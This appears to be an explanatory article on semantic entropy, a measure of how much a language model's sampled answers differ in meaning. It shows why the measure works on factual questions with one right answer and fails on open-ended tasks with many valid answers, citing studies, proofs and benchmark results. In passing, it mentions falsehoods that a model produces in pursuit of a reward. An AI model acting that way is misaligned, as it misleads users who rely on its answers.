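# Semantic entropy on open-ended tasks with many valid answers, such as hypothesis generation

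## What semantic entropy measures and why it assumes one right answer

Semantic entropy measures how much a language model's answers to one prompt differ in meaning. A model writes by drawing tokens (words or pieces of words) one after another from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can yield different answers. A researcher collects several of these answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates how evenly the answers spread over the groups. The score is zero when all the answers share one meaning, and it rises as more meanings appear and as their shares become more equal. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the measure to predict which factual questions a model will get wrong.

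That use assumes that a question has one right answer. France has one capital, so a model that answers Paris on one run, Rome on the next and London on a third is wrong at least two times out of three. But a biologist who asks for a hypothesis, or a reader who asks for a story, can accept many valid answers (ones that meet the task's requirements) with different meanings. On such open-ended tasks, the person may want wide dispersion, where answers sampled from the same prompt differ greatly in meaning. Narrow dispersion may result from how a company trained the model and have little to do with the model's knowledge.

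### From sampled answers to a number

The procedure starts by sampling n answers, usually ten, from one model to one prompt, changing only the random seed between runs. The sampling temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the model's distribution, affects the result. Kuhn and colleagues predicted errors on trivia questions best at 0.5, a compromise between the variety of answers at higher temperatures and their accuracy at lower ones. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues sampled at temperature 1. They also drew one answer at 0.1 to represent the model's best attempt, and marked that answer right or wrong.

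The next step is to group the answers into semantic clusters. Sentence A entails sentence B if B must be true whenever A is. Two answers belong to the same cluster if each entails the other, given the question. The word "Paris" alone entails nothing because it is not a statement, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails, and is entailed by, "The capital of France is Paris." A small model trained to recognise entailment can make these judgements, and so can a general-purpose language model with a suitable prompt. If two answers each mean the same as a third, they mean the same as each other, so the algorithm compares each new answer with only one member of each existing cluster and opens a new cluster if none matches. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 answers by hand to check their entailment model, which was right for 92.7% of them on one dataset and 95.5% on another.

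The last step is the entropy of the clusters:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

The sum runs over the clusters, and P(c) is the share of the model's answers that fall in cluster c. The unit is the nat if the logarithm is natural.

There are two ways to calculate P(c). The probability-weighted version adds up the probabilities the model assigned to the sampled answers in a cluster and divides by the total for all the sampled answers. An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, which makes it tiny for long answers, so Farquhar and colleagues use the average log-probability per token instead. The counting version sets P(c) to the fraction of the n sampled answers that fall in the cluster. Farquhar and colleagues devised it for GPT-4, which at the time returned text without probabilities, and it performed about as well as the probability-weighted version. McCabe, Melamed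 and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, later compared the P(c) values from the two versions and found them nearly identical on average.

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the point of clustering with made-up numbers. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over wordings is 0.94 nats. Grouping the two Paris answers by meaning gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33 nats.

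Semantic entropy in nats is easier to picture as an effective number of answers, which is the number of equally likely meanings that would produce the same entropy. It equals e raised to the semantic entropy. Four equally common meanings give an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39 nats, and an effective number of 4. If one of the four dominates, the effective number drops towards 1.

### One set of answers, three scores

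An invented example shows what happens on a question with several valid answers. A researcher asks a model for a possible explanation of why a bacterial strain survives an antibiotic, and samples ten replies. Four propose that an efflux pump expels the drug, three that an enzyme degrades it, two that a mutation has altered the drug's target, and one that the bacteria shelter in a biofilm, a slimy layer in which they live packed together. The entropy is

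−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 1.28 nats,

or 3.6 effective answers. The same ten replies also name specific genes, no two of them alike, and they divide in yet another way into inherited resistance (the pump, the enzyme and the altered target) and everything else.

| Replies grouped by | Cluster sizes | Semantic entropy (nats) | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
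| Mechanism | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.28 | 3.6 |
| Exact gene named | ten clusters of 1 | 2.30 | 10 |
| Inherited resistance or not | 9, 1 | 0.33 | 1.4 |

All four mechanisms exist, and each is reasonable to propose before anyone has tested the strain. A score of 1.28 is therefore no evidence of an error here, though the same score on a trivia question would suggest one.

The table also shows that the score depends on the grain of the clustering, which is how small a difference in meaning is enough to separate two clusters. The replies were the same in every row, yet the score went from near its minimum to its maximum. No grain is correct in general, because a doctor choosing another drug may care about the mechanism and a geneticist about the gene. Two-way entailment tends to make fine distinctions. A reply that names a particular pump gene entails the general statement "a pump expels the drug",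 but the general statement does not entail the specific reply, so the rule, strictly applied, puts them in separate clusters. A paragraph-long hypothesis nearly always contains some detail that the other nine lack, so strict entailment would push the score for such answers to the top of the scale whether or not the ideas differed.

Clustering can also be too fine or too coarse on factual questions. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model in the experiments of Farquhar and colleagues sometimes answered 1 October 1998 and sometimes just 1998. The clustering separated these answers, so the model was flagged even though it had been consistent. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post by OATML, the Oxford research group behind the method, gives an example of the opposite error. The system merged "brain" and "central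 nervous system" as answers to a question about which organ encephalitis inflames, where the difference matters. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) tested such comparisons in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*. Across 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed mainly in length, entailment models gave a mean similarity of only 0.29. General-purpose sentence encoders gave 0.91 to pairs that contradicted each other on the key fact. *Robust Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Ended Text Generation*, a student project outline from the University of Oxford, lists long answers and specialised subjects among the cases where entailment models can fail. Scientific hypotheses are usually both long and specialised.

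Some newer methods limit cluster width. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) represents answers as points in space and rejects any grouping with a cluster wider than a set threshold, since clusters that are too broad lower the entropy. Someone still has to set the threshold by judging which differences count.

The gene row also shows that the number of samples limits the score. Ten answers can form at most ten clusters, so the counting version cannot exceed ln 10, or 2.30 nats. In general, the maximum for n samples is ln n, which is 1.61 for five samples and 4.61 for a hundred. Raw scores from experiments with different n are therefore not comparable. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides the entropy by ln n to put all scores between 0 and 1. But then ten different answers out of ten and a hundred out of a hundred both score 1, although the hundred are evidence of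 a much larger supply of different answers.

### Why ten samples undercount the answers

Even below the ceiling, small samples give scores that are too low on average. A meaning the model produces one time in fifty will probably not appear in ten draws. The calculation then treats its probability as zero and divides that probability among the meanings that did appear, which makes the distribution look more concentrated than it is. McCabe and colleagues give a rough threshold, assuming that the frequencies of meanings follow Zipf's law, where the second most common is half as frequent as the most common, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With only five meanings, the rarest has an expected count below one in a sample of ten, and open-ended tasks usually have far more than five.

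Ecologists meet the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they happened to catch, and McCabe and colleagues borrow their solution. It relies on f₁, the number of meanings seen exactly once. If many meanings have appeared only once, many others have probably not appeared at all. The Good-Turing formula estimates the share of the model's output that belongs to meanings already seen as

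C = 1 − f₁/n.

In the antibiotic example, only the biofilm reply is a singleton, so C is 0.9, and the researcher should expect about a tenth of further replies to express a new meaning. Dividing the four observed meanings by 0.9 gives an estimated total of 4.4. This estimate is rough because the division is exact only if the meanings are equally common.

A corrected entropy, due to the statisticians Chao and Shen, first shrinks each observed share p to Cp. It then divides each term of the sum by the chance that a meaning with that share would appear at least once in n draws:

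corrected entropy = −Σ Cp ln(Cp) / (1 − (1 − Cp)ⁿ)

For the mechanisms, this correction raises the score from 1.28 to 1.45 nats and the effective number of answers from 3.6 to 4.3. It fails for the genes because all ten replies are singletons, so C is zero and the formula is undefined. This happens often in open-ended tasks, and McCabe and colleagues built a hybrid estimator to handle it. When every answer differs, they estimate the number of meanings from the pattern of entailment probabilities between answers, which captures near-matches that yes-or-no clustering discards. Otherwise, they use the larger of that estimate and the Good-Turing one. They then replace C in the corrected entropy with the number of meanings observed divided by the estimated total.

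They tested the correction on five models of up to 12 billion parameters by comparing scores from ten samples with the score from 100, which they treated as the truth. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with up to 15 reference answers each, the mean squared error of the ordinary counting score was between 1.64 and 2.04, depending on the model. The hybrid reduced it to between 0.69 and 0.83. They also had GPT-4-turbo generate questions with several correct answers each, up to 722 in one case, and kept 131 after a human annotator removed duplicates and questions with only one answer. On this set the worst error fell from 1.91 to 0.73. The hybrid had the lowest error for every model and dataset, though it greatly overestimated the score on three questions where a very rare second meaning appeared among the first ten samples. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a later survey, notes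 that the probability-weighted version has the same downward bias.

The 100-sample benchmark also has an upper limit. A model that gave 722 answers with equal probability would have a semantic entropy of 6.58 nats, but the benchmark cannot exceed 4.61 nats. For tasks with very many valid answers, even the corrected scores therefore come from a comparison with a benchmark that is too low.

### The record on factual questions

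Farquhar and colleagues published the best-known test of the method in *Nature* in June 2024. They used five sets of questions: TriviaQA (trivia), SQuAD (general knowledge), BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open (real Google searches) and SVAMP (school arithmetic). They tested LLaMA 2 Chat, Falcon Instruct and Mistral Instruct models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, all long since surpassed by newer models. If a dataset included passages containing the answers, the researchers withheld them, because models given the passages made too few mistakes to study.

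The main metric was AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings, 0.698 for a method that asks the model whether its own answer is true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal states. The gap between semantic entropy and entropy over wordings is the clearest evidence that grouping answers by meaning helps detect wrong ones.

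In the earlier paper, Kuhn and colleagues sampled ten answers per trivia question from a model. The ten answers had 1.89 distinct meanings on average for questions the model got right and 3.89 for those it got wrong. They chose question answering because it has relatively clear right answers.

Farquhar and colleagues aimed to detect confabulation, an arbitrary wrong answer that changes from one sample to the next. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model may name the correct mutation of a protein on one run and a neighbouring mutation on another. They excluded consistent errors learned from bad training data, falsehoods that a model produces in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. These errors can look like confabulation to a user, but repeated sampling does not reveal them.

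They also did not distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, which matters a great deal for open-ended tasks. Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread in answers that comes from the task itself, because several answers are valid. Epistemic uncertainty is the gap between the model's distribution of answers and the correct distribution, due to what the model does not know. Semantic entropy adds the two together, and researchers have since proved that entropy alone cannot separate them. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) raises a related problem with ambiguous questions, and avoids the mixture by asking a model for the different ways to read a question and clustering those readings instead of answers.

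One experiment in the *Nature* paper came close to an open-ended task. GPT-4 wrote short biographies of 21 little-documented people, and the researchers tried to find the false claims, which made up 45 of the 150 claims. Resampling a sentence did not work because one version would describe the person's family and the next their profession, so the spread reflected a choice of topic. The researchers instead broke each biography into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and computed semantic entropy on new answers to those questions. This worked better than either baseline, but it relied on turning an open task into a set of closed ones, which is not possible when the task is to choose what to propose.

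### The assumption of a single meaning

Hoche and colleagues explicitly state the underlying assumption that all correct answers to a question belong to one class of meaning. They use it to train a better comparison model on sampled answers to factual questions, treating any two correct answers as equivalent and a correct and an incorrect answer as different. On factual questions, using the trained model in existing uncertainty methods improved results in 120 of 126 settings, and their best variant reached a mean AUROC of 0.76, against 0.68 for the strongest baseline. Applied to the antibiotic question, this labeling would treat "a pump expels the drug" and "an enzyme degrades the drug" as equivalent because both are valid, and a model trained on such labels would learn to ignore the difference between mechanisms.

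Semantic entropy describes the distribution of meanings in a model's answers, and it is equally well defined for questions about capital cities and for requests for stories. The assumption that there is one right answer comes from reading a high value as a sign of error, not from the measure itself.

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) raise a broader objection in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. They argue that semantic entropy and most related methods are forms of unsupervised clustering, which measure whether a model's answers agree with one another but not whether they agree with the facts. A model that gives the same false answer every time therefore gets the best possible score. They add that the methods disagree about which questions are uncertain. When they took the tenth of a set of science questions that each method rated most uncertain, only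 13% of the questions picked by either semantic entropy or a related graph-based method were picked by both.

Agreement and correctness do go together on factual questions, and the AUROC of 0.790 supports this. Chen and colleagues argue that easy cases dominate such averages, while the most damaging confident errors go undetected. Both points hold, and which matters more depends on how much harm a missed error does.

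Chen and colleagues are less convincing on open-ended tasks. They answer the objection that creative work has no single truth by saying that variety in expression should not hide factual errors. In their example, a legal argument can take many forms, but the case it cites is either real or invented. This is right about citations and drug doses, but the four antibiotic mechanisms are different claims, not one claim expressed four ways. A checker could confirm every factual statement in the ten replies, and the replies would still propose different things. Chen and colleagues also hold that evaluating uncertainty methods on creative writing is unsound, because AUROC needs a definite line between success and failure. This is a fair warning about AUROC, but dispersion may still have another use on such tasks.

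### Four combinations

Dispersion and quality can vary independently. Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, illustrate this with the question "What is a date?", where "date" can mean a calendar day, a fruit or a romantic meeting. They imagine several models answering it. One model gives only acceptable answers, each with a different meaning. Another also gives answers that all differ in meaning, but some of them are unacceptable. Both models get the same semantic entropy.

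A request for hypotheses should ideally produce high dispersion with good answers. The model spreads its probability over several valid answers, and the uncertainty is aleatoric. High dispersion with bad answers usually points to missing knowledge. For example, when asked about the function of STARD10, a protein that transports lipids, a LLaMA 2 model linked it to the cell's skeleton, cell division and lipid metabolism on different runs. A high sampling temperature can cause the same pattern by making improbable tokens more common. Clustering the answers too finely can also make the measured dispersion high when they hardly differ.

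Chen and colleagues worry about bad answers with low dispersion. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) records a model that was asked for a third divided by a half, which is two-thirds. The model read the third as a 3 and repeatedly answered 6, so the semantic entropy was 0.0. Models can make such errors even when they know the right answer. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) studied wrong answers to questions that the same model answered correctly under a plainer prompt, and found that the model was highly certain in 9% to 43% of them.

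On a question with one right answer, low dispersion among good answers usually means that the model has the answer. On an open-ended task, it can mean that the model keeps giving the same valid answer and omits many others. This may result from a low temperature, a narrowly worded prompt, or mode collapse, in which a model's outputs concentrate on a few of the answers it could give. If all ten replies about the resistant strain had proposed an efflux pump, each would have been sensible, but the researcher would have had one hypothesis to test instead of at least four.

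## Factual questions with one valid answer and with several

Some factual questions have a short, known list of valid answers. For example, heat, fuel and oxygen are all valid answers to "Name one component of the fire triangle." A model that knows all three might give each a third of the time, and its semantic entropy would be ln 3, or 1.10 nats. A model would have the same semantic entropy if it didn't know which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack and guessed insulin, cortisol and dopamine equally often. Because researchers can check every answer against a list, questions with several known answers are the simplest setting for measuring how extra valid answers affect semantic entropy.

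### Two sources of uncertainty in one equation

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, treat a question as a choice among semantic clusters and compare two distributions over them. The model's distribution, p, gives the share of its answers in each cluster. The right distribution, p*, gives the share that each answer should have. They define total uncertainty as the cross-entropy of the two, −Σ p*(y) ln p(y), which splits exactly into two terms:

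CE(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ∥ p)

H(p*), the entropy of the right distribution, is the aleatoric uncertainty, which training cannot reduce. KL(p* ∥ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σ p*(y) ln [p*(y) / p(y)], is the epistemic uncertainty. It is zero when the model's distribution matches the right one, and it grows as the model gives too little probability to some answers.

Someone deciding whether to trust a model wants to know the divergence. Semantic entropy is H(p), the entropy of the model's own distribution, which does not appear in the equation. It can substitute for the divergence only if the two rise and fall together, which depends on p*.

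### One right answer

When only one answer is right, p* assigns it a probability of 1, so H(p*) is zero and the divergence reduces to −ln p(right answer). The divergence is 0.11 nats for a model that gives the right answer 90% of the time and 2.30 nats for one that gives it 10% of the time.

Under this condition, high entropy has to mean high epistemic uncertainty. If a model's answers are widely spread, no single answer can have a large share, so the right one cannot either. Suppose there are ten possible meanings and the entropy is 1.5 nats. The most lopsided distribution with that entropy gives 62% to one answer and divides the rest evenly among the other nine. Even if the favourite is right, the divergence is −ln 0.62, or 0.48 nats, and it is higher in every other case. For K possible answers, Tomov and colleagues prove that the divergence is at least −ln α, where α is the largest share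 that any answer can have at the observed entropy H(p). It solves

−α ln α − (1 − α) ln[(1 − α)/(K − 1)] = H(p)

The guarantee for low entropy is weaker and depends on the model's average performance, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. If the entropy is at most 0.325 nats, one answer has a share of at least 90%. The divergence is at most 0.11 nats if that answer is right, but at least 2.30 nats if it is wrong, because the right answer then has a share of at most 10%. A model with a low average divergence therefore cannot make many such errors.

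Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's divergence averages 0.3 nats over all questions, and that its entropy is below 0.325 on 80% of them. The share of these confident answers that are right is then at least

1 − 0.3 / (2.30 × 0.8) = 0.84

The bound loosens if the model performs poorly on average or is rarely confident. It also allows the consistent errors that worry Chen and colleagues in up to 16% of the confident answers in this example. But the two results together explain why semantic entropy did well on trivia. When a question has one right answer, a high score guarantees some epistemic uncertainty, and a low score from a good model makes epistemic uncertainty unlikely.

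### Several right answers

Both guarantees no longer hold when p* can take any shape. Tomov and colleagues prove that no quantity calculated from p alone can then determine the divergence. For any model distribution p over K answers, the divergence is zero if p* equals p. If the only right answer is instead the one with the lowest probability under p, the divergence is −ln of that probability, which is at least ln K because the lowest of K probabilities is at most 1/K. Any quantity calculated from p is the same in both cases.

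Suppose a model is asked about the fire triangle and answers heat, fuel and oxygen a third of the time each. Its semantic entropy is the same whether the question makes only one of those answers valid or all three.

| Valid answers, equally weighted | Semantic entropy (nats) | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, fuel and oxygen | 1.10 | 0 |
| Heat and fuel | 1.10 | 0.41 |
| Oxygen only | 1.10 | 1.10 |

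The result holds for semantic entropy and every other summary of p, including the number of clusters and the share of the largest cluster. Better sampling does not help either, because H(p) in this table is already exact. The same applies to the small-sample correction by McCabe and colleagues, which brings an estimate closer to the true H(p).

A common alternative is to ask several models and measure how much they disagree, usually as the mutual information between the answer and the choice of model. This is the entropy of the pooled answers minus the average entropy of each model's answers. If one model always names heat, another fuel and a third oxygen, their disagreement is at its maximum, ln 3, even though the pooled answers match the right distribution exactly and the divergence is zero.

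The trouble comes from not knowing p*, and partial knowledge of it would help. Suppose a user knows that a question has three equally good answers. A model that answers "heat" 90% of the time and gives each of the other two answers 5% of the time has an entropy of only 0.39 nats but a divergence of 0.93. A model that gives all three equally often has the maximum entropy and a divergence of zero, so low entropy is the bad sign here. Tomov and colleagues point out that the same reversal holds whenever the right distribution is known to be close to uniform, so the same score must be read in opposite ways on different tasks.

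### Building a test with known answers

To test the theory, Tomov and colleagues needed questions for which they knew p*. They started with two existing datasets, MAQA (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024), which contains clear questions with several answers each, and AmbigQA, which contains real search questions, many of which can be read in more than one way. They used a model to rewrite each question to ask for exactly one answer, so that "What are the essential components of the fire triangle?" became "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?"

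They then estimated p* from how often English Wikipedia states each fact. They searched for passages that mention both the subject and a candidate answer, and used a language model to check that each passage asserts the fact. For the fire triangle, they counted 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, or shares of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. They dropped questions with an answer that never appeared, which left 468 questions in MAQA* and 2,553 in AmbigQA*, where the star marks the added distributions. The average entropy of p* is 1.11 nats in MAQA*, or about three effective answers, and 0.64 in AmbigQA*, or about two.

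They sampled 30 answers per question from the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B. The metric is the chance that a score ranks a question with a larger divergence above one with a smaller divergence. It is interpreted like AUROC but does not require dividing answers into right and wrong. The table gives the range over the six models for single-model scores, and the range over the base and instruction-tuned groups for disagreement between models.

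| Score | TriviaQA, one right answer | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the likeliest wording | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Small neural network reading the model's internal states | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Disagreement between three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

On MAQA*, semantic entropy performed close to the level of guessing. Disagreement between models, the most dependable score on trivia, fell to that level too. Scores based on internal states did only slightly better, although the proof doesn't cover them because internal states contain more than the distribution of answers. Performance fell steadily as the entropy of p* rose, and for the most open questions many of the scores ranked questions in the wrong order, as the theory predicts.

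As model size increased across four versions of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, semantic entropy's score rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA*. Small models often know none of the valid answers and guess widely, so high entropy still indicates ignorance. Larger models know more of the valid answers, so the remaining variation in their responses is a weaker sign of what they don't know.

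The estimate of p* is the most debatable part of the test. The results barely changed when the researchers took their counts from other text collections. For Gemma 3 12B, semantic entropy scored 0.55 on MAQA* with Wikipedia or RedPajama and 0.53 with the Pile. But all three sets of counts reflect how often people write about a fact, and a fact that people mention less often is just as valid.

Using p* as the target also penalizes models that are correct but narrow. A model that always answers "heat" when asked for a component of the fire triangle is right every time, but its divergence is about 1.9 nats when the two missing answers get the floor probability of 0.01 that Tomov and colleagues assign. The instruction-tuned models had near-zero entropy for most questions, including those with several valid answers, so part of the failure on MAQA* comes from counting a narrow but correct model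 as an ignorant one. The narrowness would matter to a person who wants a range of hypotheses, but not to one who wants a single component of the fire triangle.

### Counting any valid answer as correct

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) avoid this difficulty by marking an answer correct if it appears anywhere on the list of valid answers. They built 539 triplets of related questions from MAQA. In each triplet, one question has a single right answer, one asks for any item from a list (such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one leaves out information needed to answer it. GPT-5 drafted the questions and graduate students checked and edited them. The questions in a triplet have similar subjects and formats, so differences in the scores are easier to attribute to the number of valid answers.

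The researchers compared 16 uncertainty methods on five models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. They scored each method by the prediction-rejection ratio, which assumes that a system declines to answer the questions it rates most uncertain, up to 75% of them. If the ratings are good, the remaining answers are more accurate. The ratio divides the gain in accuracy over random rejection by the gain that a perfect ranking would achieve, so 0 is random and 1 is ideal.

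Averaged over the five models, all 16 methods performed worse on questions with several valid answers than on questions with one. Semantic entropy fell from 0.589 to 0.429. Semantic density, which measures how much probability lies close in meaning to the model's main answer, was the best method on single-answer questions and fell from 0.644 to 0.392. Asked-for confidence, in which the model is shown its own answer and gives a probability that the answer is correct, fell the most, from 0.611 to 0.262.

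These averages conceal large differences between models.

| Model | Semantic entropy, one answer | Semantic entropy, several | Asked-for confidence, one answer | Asked-for confidence, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.611 | 0.640 | 0.427 | 0.201 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.605 | 0.484 | 0.437 | 0.338 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.533 | 0.530 | 0.572 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.743 | 0.237 | 0.764 | 0.076 |
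| GPT-4.1 | 0.454 | 0.252 | 0.855 | 0.295 |

Semantic entropy held up on two of the three smaller models but lost most of its value on Llama 3.3 70B. This fits the size effect that Tomov and colleagues found in Gemma 3, although the two studies use different metrics. Asked-for confidence scored lower on every model. Goloburda and colleagues describe it as still competitive on GPT-4.1, but that is true only relative to other methods on the same questions. Its score of 0.295 nearly matches the best of them, at 0.296, but is far below its own 0.855.

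The figures for GPT-4.1 also rest on few errors. It got 28 of the 539 single-answer questions wrong and 44 of the questions with several answers, so the ranking of a handful of errors can change the ratio considerably. Llama 3.3 70B made 62 and 83 errors, and its drop is so large and consistent across methods that the ranking of a few errors is unlikely to explain it. Goloburda and colleagues left out reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, so their results do not show how large the drop would be for those models.

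### The penalty for each extra valid answer

A short calculation explains why good answers look uncertain. Suppose a question has N equally valid answers and a model knows all of them. It gives each one a probability of 1/N. A common uncertainty score for a single answer is the negative logarithm of its probability:

−ln(1/N) = ln N

Every correct answer therefore receives a penalty of ln N, although the model has made no mistake. Semantic entropy averages these penalties over the N answers, so it contains the same ln N. In Tomov and colleagues' equation, this is the term H(p*), which depends only on the task.

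The penalty is 1.39 nats with four valid answers and 3.40 with thirty. If a question has one right answer and the model gives it a probability of only 0.3, that answer scores −ln 0.3, or 1.20 nats. A system that rejects the highest scores first would therefore reject a certain-to-be-valid answer to the four-answer question before it rejected an answer that the model gets right less than a third of the time.

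If every question had the same N, the penalty would raise all of a fully informed model's scores equally and leave their ranking unchanged. The ranking changes because N varies. In the part of MAQA from which Goloburda and colleagues drew their questions, the number of answers averages 4.5 with a standard deviation of 2.6, and it surely varies more across the questions a user asks a chatbot. Subtracting ln N would remove the penalty, but only someone who knows both N and that the answers should be equally common can do this.

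### Asking for the whole list at once

Yang and colleagues, who created MAQA, reached a more favourable conclusion from some of the same questions. They found that entropy and consistency still help to predict errors when several answers are valid. The full MAQA set has 2,042 questions on world knowledge, mathematics and common sense, which they compared with similar single-answer questions.

Consistency performed almost equally well on single-answer questions and on MAQA, with average AUROCs of 78.7 and 78.1 (guessing gives 50). The researchers measured it by sampling five responses per question and checking how far they matched. The AUROC for entropy fell from 66.4 to 61.2. They calculated entropy from the model's distribution over the first token of each answer, which takes less compute than semantic entropy because it needs no repeated sampling.

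The difference comes from their prompts, which requested all the answers in one response, whereas Tomov and colleagues and Goloburda and colleagues requested one answer. A model that knows the fire triangle will list heat, fuel and oxygen on every run, so its five lists will overlap completely, while a model that does not know it will produce different lists. The complete list is now the single right answer, so the entropy of the right distribution over lists is zero. The proofs for one right answer therefore apply again, and they predict the good result for consistency.

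First-token entropy benefits less from the change because several valid items could still come next when the model starts to write an item. Yang and colleagues found that as the number of valid answers rose, the probability of the most likely token fell while the combined probability of the top five stayed about constant, so the model was dividing about the same probability among more candidates. Asking the model to list the answers from most to least common improved the AUROC, especially for long lists. This makes sense because a fixed order leaves fewer valid choices at each position.

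Asking for the list therefore fixes the problem for questions whose answers are few and short. Yang and colleagues included 50 questions with more than ten answers, averaging 33 each, such as the members of the Commonwealth. They kept to short answers because long ones are harder to judge. Nobody can list every possible plot for a story, and two excellent lists of ten plots might have none in common.

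### Showing the model an earlier answer

Other repairs keep the request for one answer and gather extra evidence about the model. In *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (2024), Yadkori and colleagues proposed iterative prompting, which involves asking a question, adding the model's answer to a new prompt as a possible answer, and asking again. The added answer should not sway a model that has learned the valid answers, but a model that is guessing may adopt it.

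The score measures how strongly the second answer depends on the first. As Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, describe it, it is the divergence between the joint distribution of the answers and the product of their separate distributions. For two rounds this is

I(Y₁; Y₂) = Σ P(y₁, y₂) ln [P(y₁, y₂) / (P(y₁) P(y₂))]

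where P(y₁, y₂) is the probability of answering y₁ to the plain question and then y₂ after seeing y₁. If the second answer is independent of the first, the fraction equals 1 everywhere and the score is zero.

Iterative prompting can distinguish two models that have the same semantic entropy. For example, two models might each answer heat, fuel or oxygen with equal probability when first asked. If the first model's answers don't depend on earlier answers in the prompt, all nine pairs of answers have a probability of 1/9, and the score is zero. If the second model repeats whatever answer the prompt suggests, only the three matching pairs occur, each with a probability of 1/3, and the score is ln 3.

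This is possible because the proof by Tomov and colleagues covers only functions of p, the distribution of answers to the original prompt. Iterative prompting also uses the distribution of answers to a changed prompt, which can differ between two models with the same p. The proof therefore doesn't apply to iterative prompting, but the method needs an assumption about how the change in a model's answers relates to its knowledge.

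The assumption that a model ignores suggestions when it has learned the answer can fail in ordinary ways. A model that has learned all three answers may accept "heat" because it is a good answer. It may also avoid repeating "heat" and choose evenly between fuel and oxygen. The six ordered pairs of different answers then have a probability of 1/6 each, and the score is ln 1.5, or 0.41 nats, even though the model has learned every valid answer. People who ask for a second hypothesis usually want the model to avoid repeating the first.

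In the tests of Tomov and colleagues, iterative prompting did about as well as semantic entropy on every dataset, with scores of 0.69 to 0.90 on TriviaQA, 0.53 to 0.60 on MAQA* and 0.56 to 0.66 on AmbigQA*. Tomov and colleagues consider the assumption unrealistic and cite research on how models handle prompts that contradict their knowledge. Iterative prompting did even worse in the tests of Staliūnaitė and colleagues with Qwen3 14B, where its prediction-rejection ratio was 0.014 on AmbigQA, against 0.421 for semantic entropy, and 0.204 on TriviaQA, against 0.641. So iterative prompting does not work on questions with several answers, even though it doesn't have the flaw that the proof identifies.

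### Clarifying the question

If the several answers come from several readings of a question, it helps to settle the reading first. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, do this automatically. For "Who is the president of this country?", one model writes clarifications such as "This country refers to the US". A model then answers the question under each clarification, and the researchers split the entropy of the pooled answers:

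H(Y | X) = I(Y; C | X) + average over C of H(Y | X, C)

Hou and colleagues interpret the mutual information I(Y; C | X) as the uncertainty due to ambiguity, where X is the question, C a clarification and Y the answer. This mutual information measures how much the answer changes from one clarification to another. They attribute the average entropy that remains once the question is clear to the model's lack of knowledge.

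They tested whether the ambiguity term can identify ambiguous questions, using GPT-3.5 to answer 200 questions from AmbigQA. The term's AUROC was 71.7, compared with 54.9 for semantic entropy. It rose to 89.8 when people wrote the clarifications, which means that much of the error came from poor clarifications. On a set of deliberately vague instructions, the term scored 81.3 and semantic entropy scored 66.0.

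None of this helps with the fire triangle, because the request is already clear. Clarifications add nothing, so the mutual information is zero and the whole 1.10 nats is counted as missing knowledge. A model that can name all three components would appear to lack as much knowledge as one that guesses. Hou and colleagues state that the remaining entropy estimates the model's missing knowledge only if ambiguity in the input is the sole source of aleatoric uncertainty.

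One could extend the method by treating each valid answer as a clarification, as in "Name one component of the fire triangle, namely the gas". But someone has to supply the valid answers, and if the model supplies them and gets one wrong, the method will count the resulting error as ambiguity.

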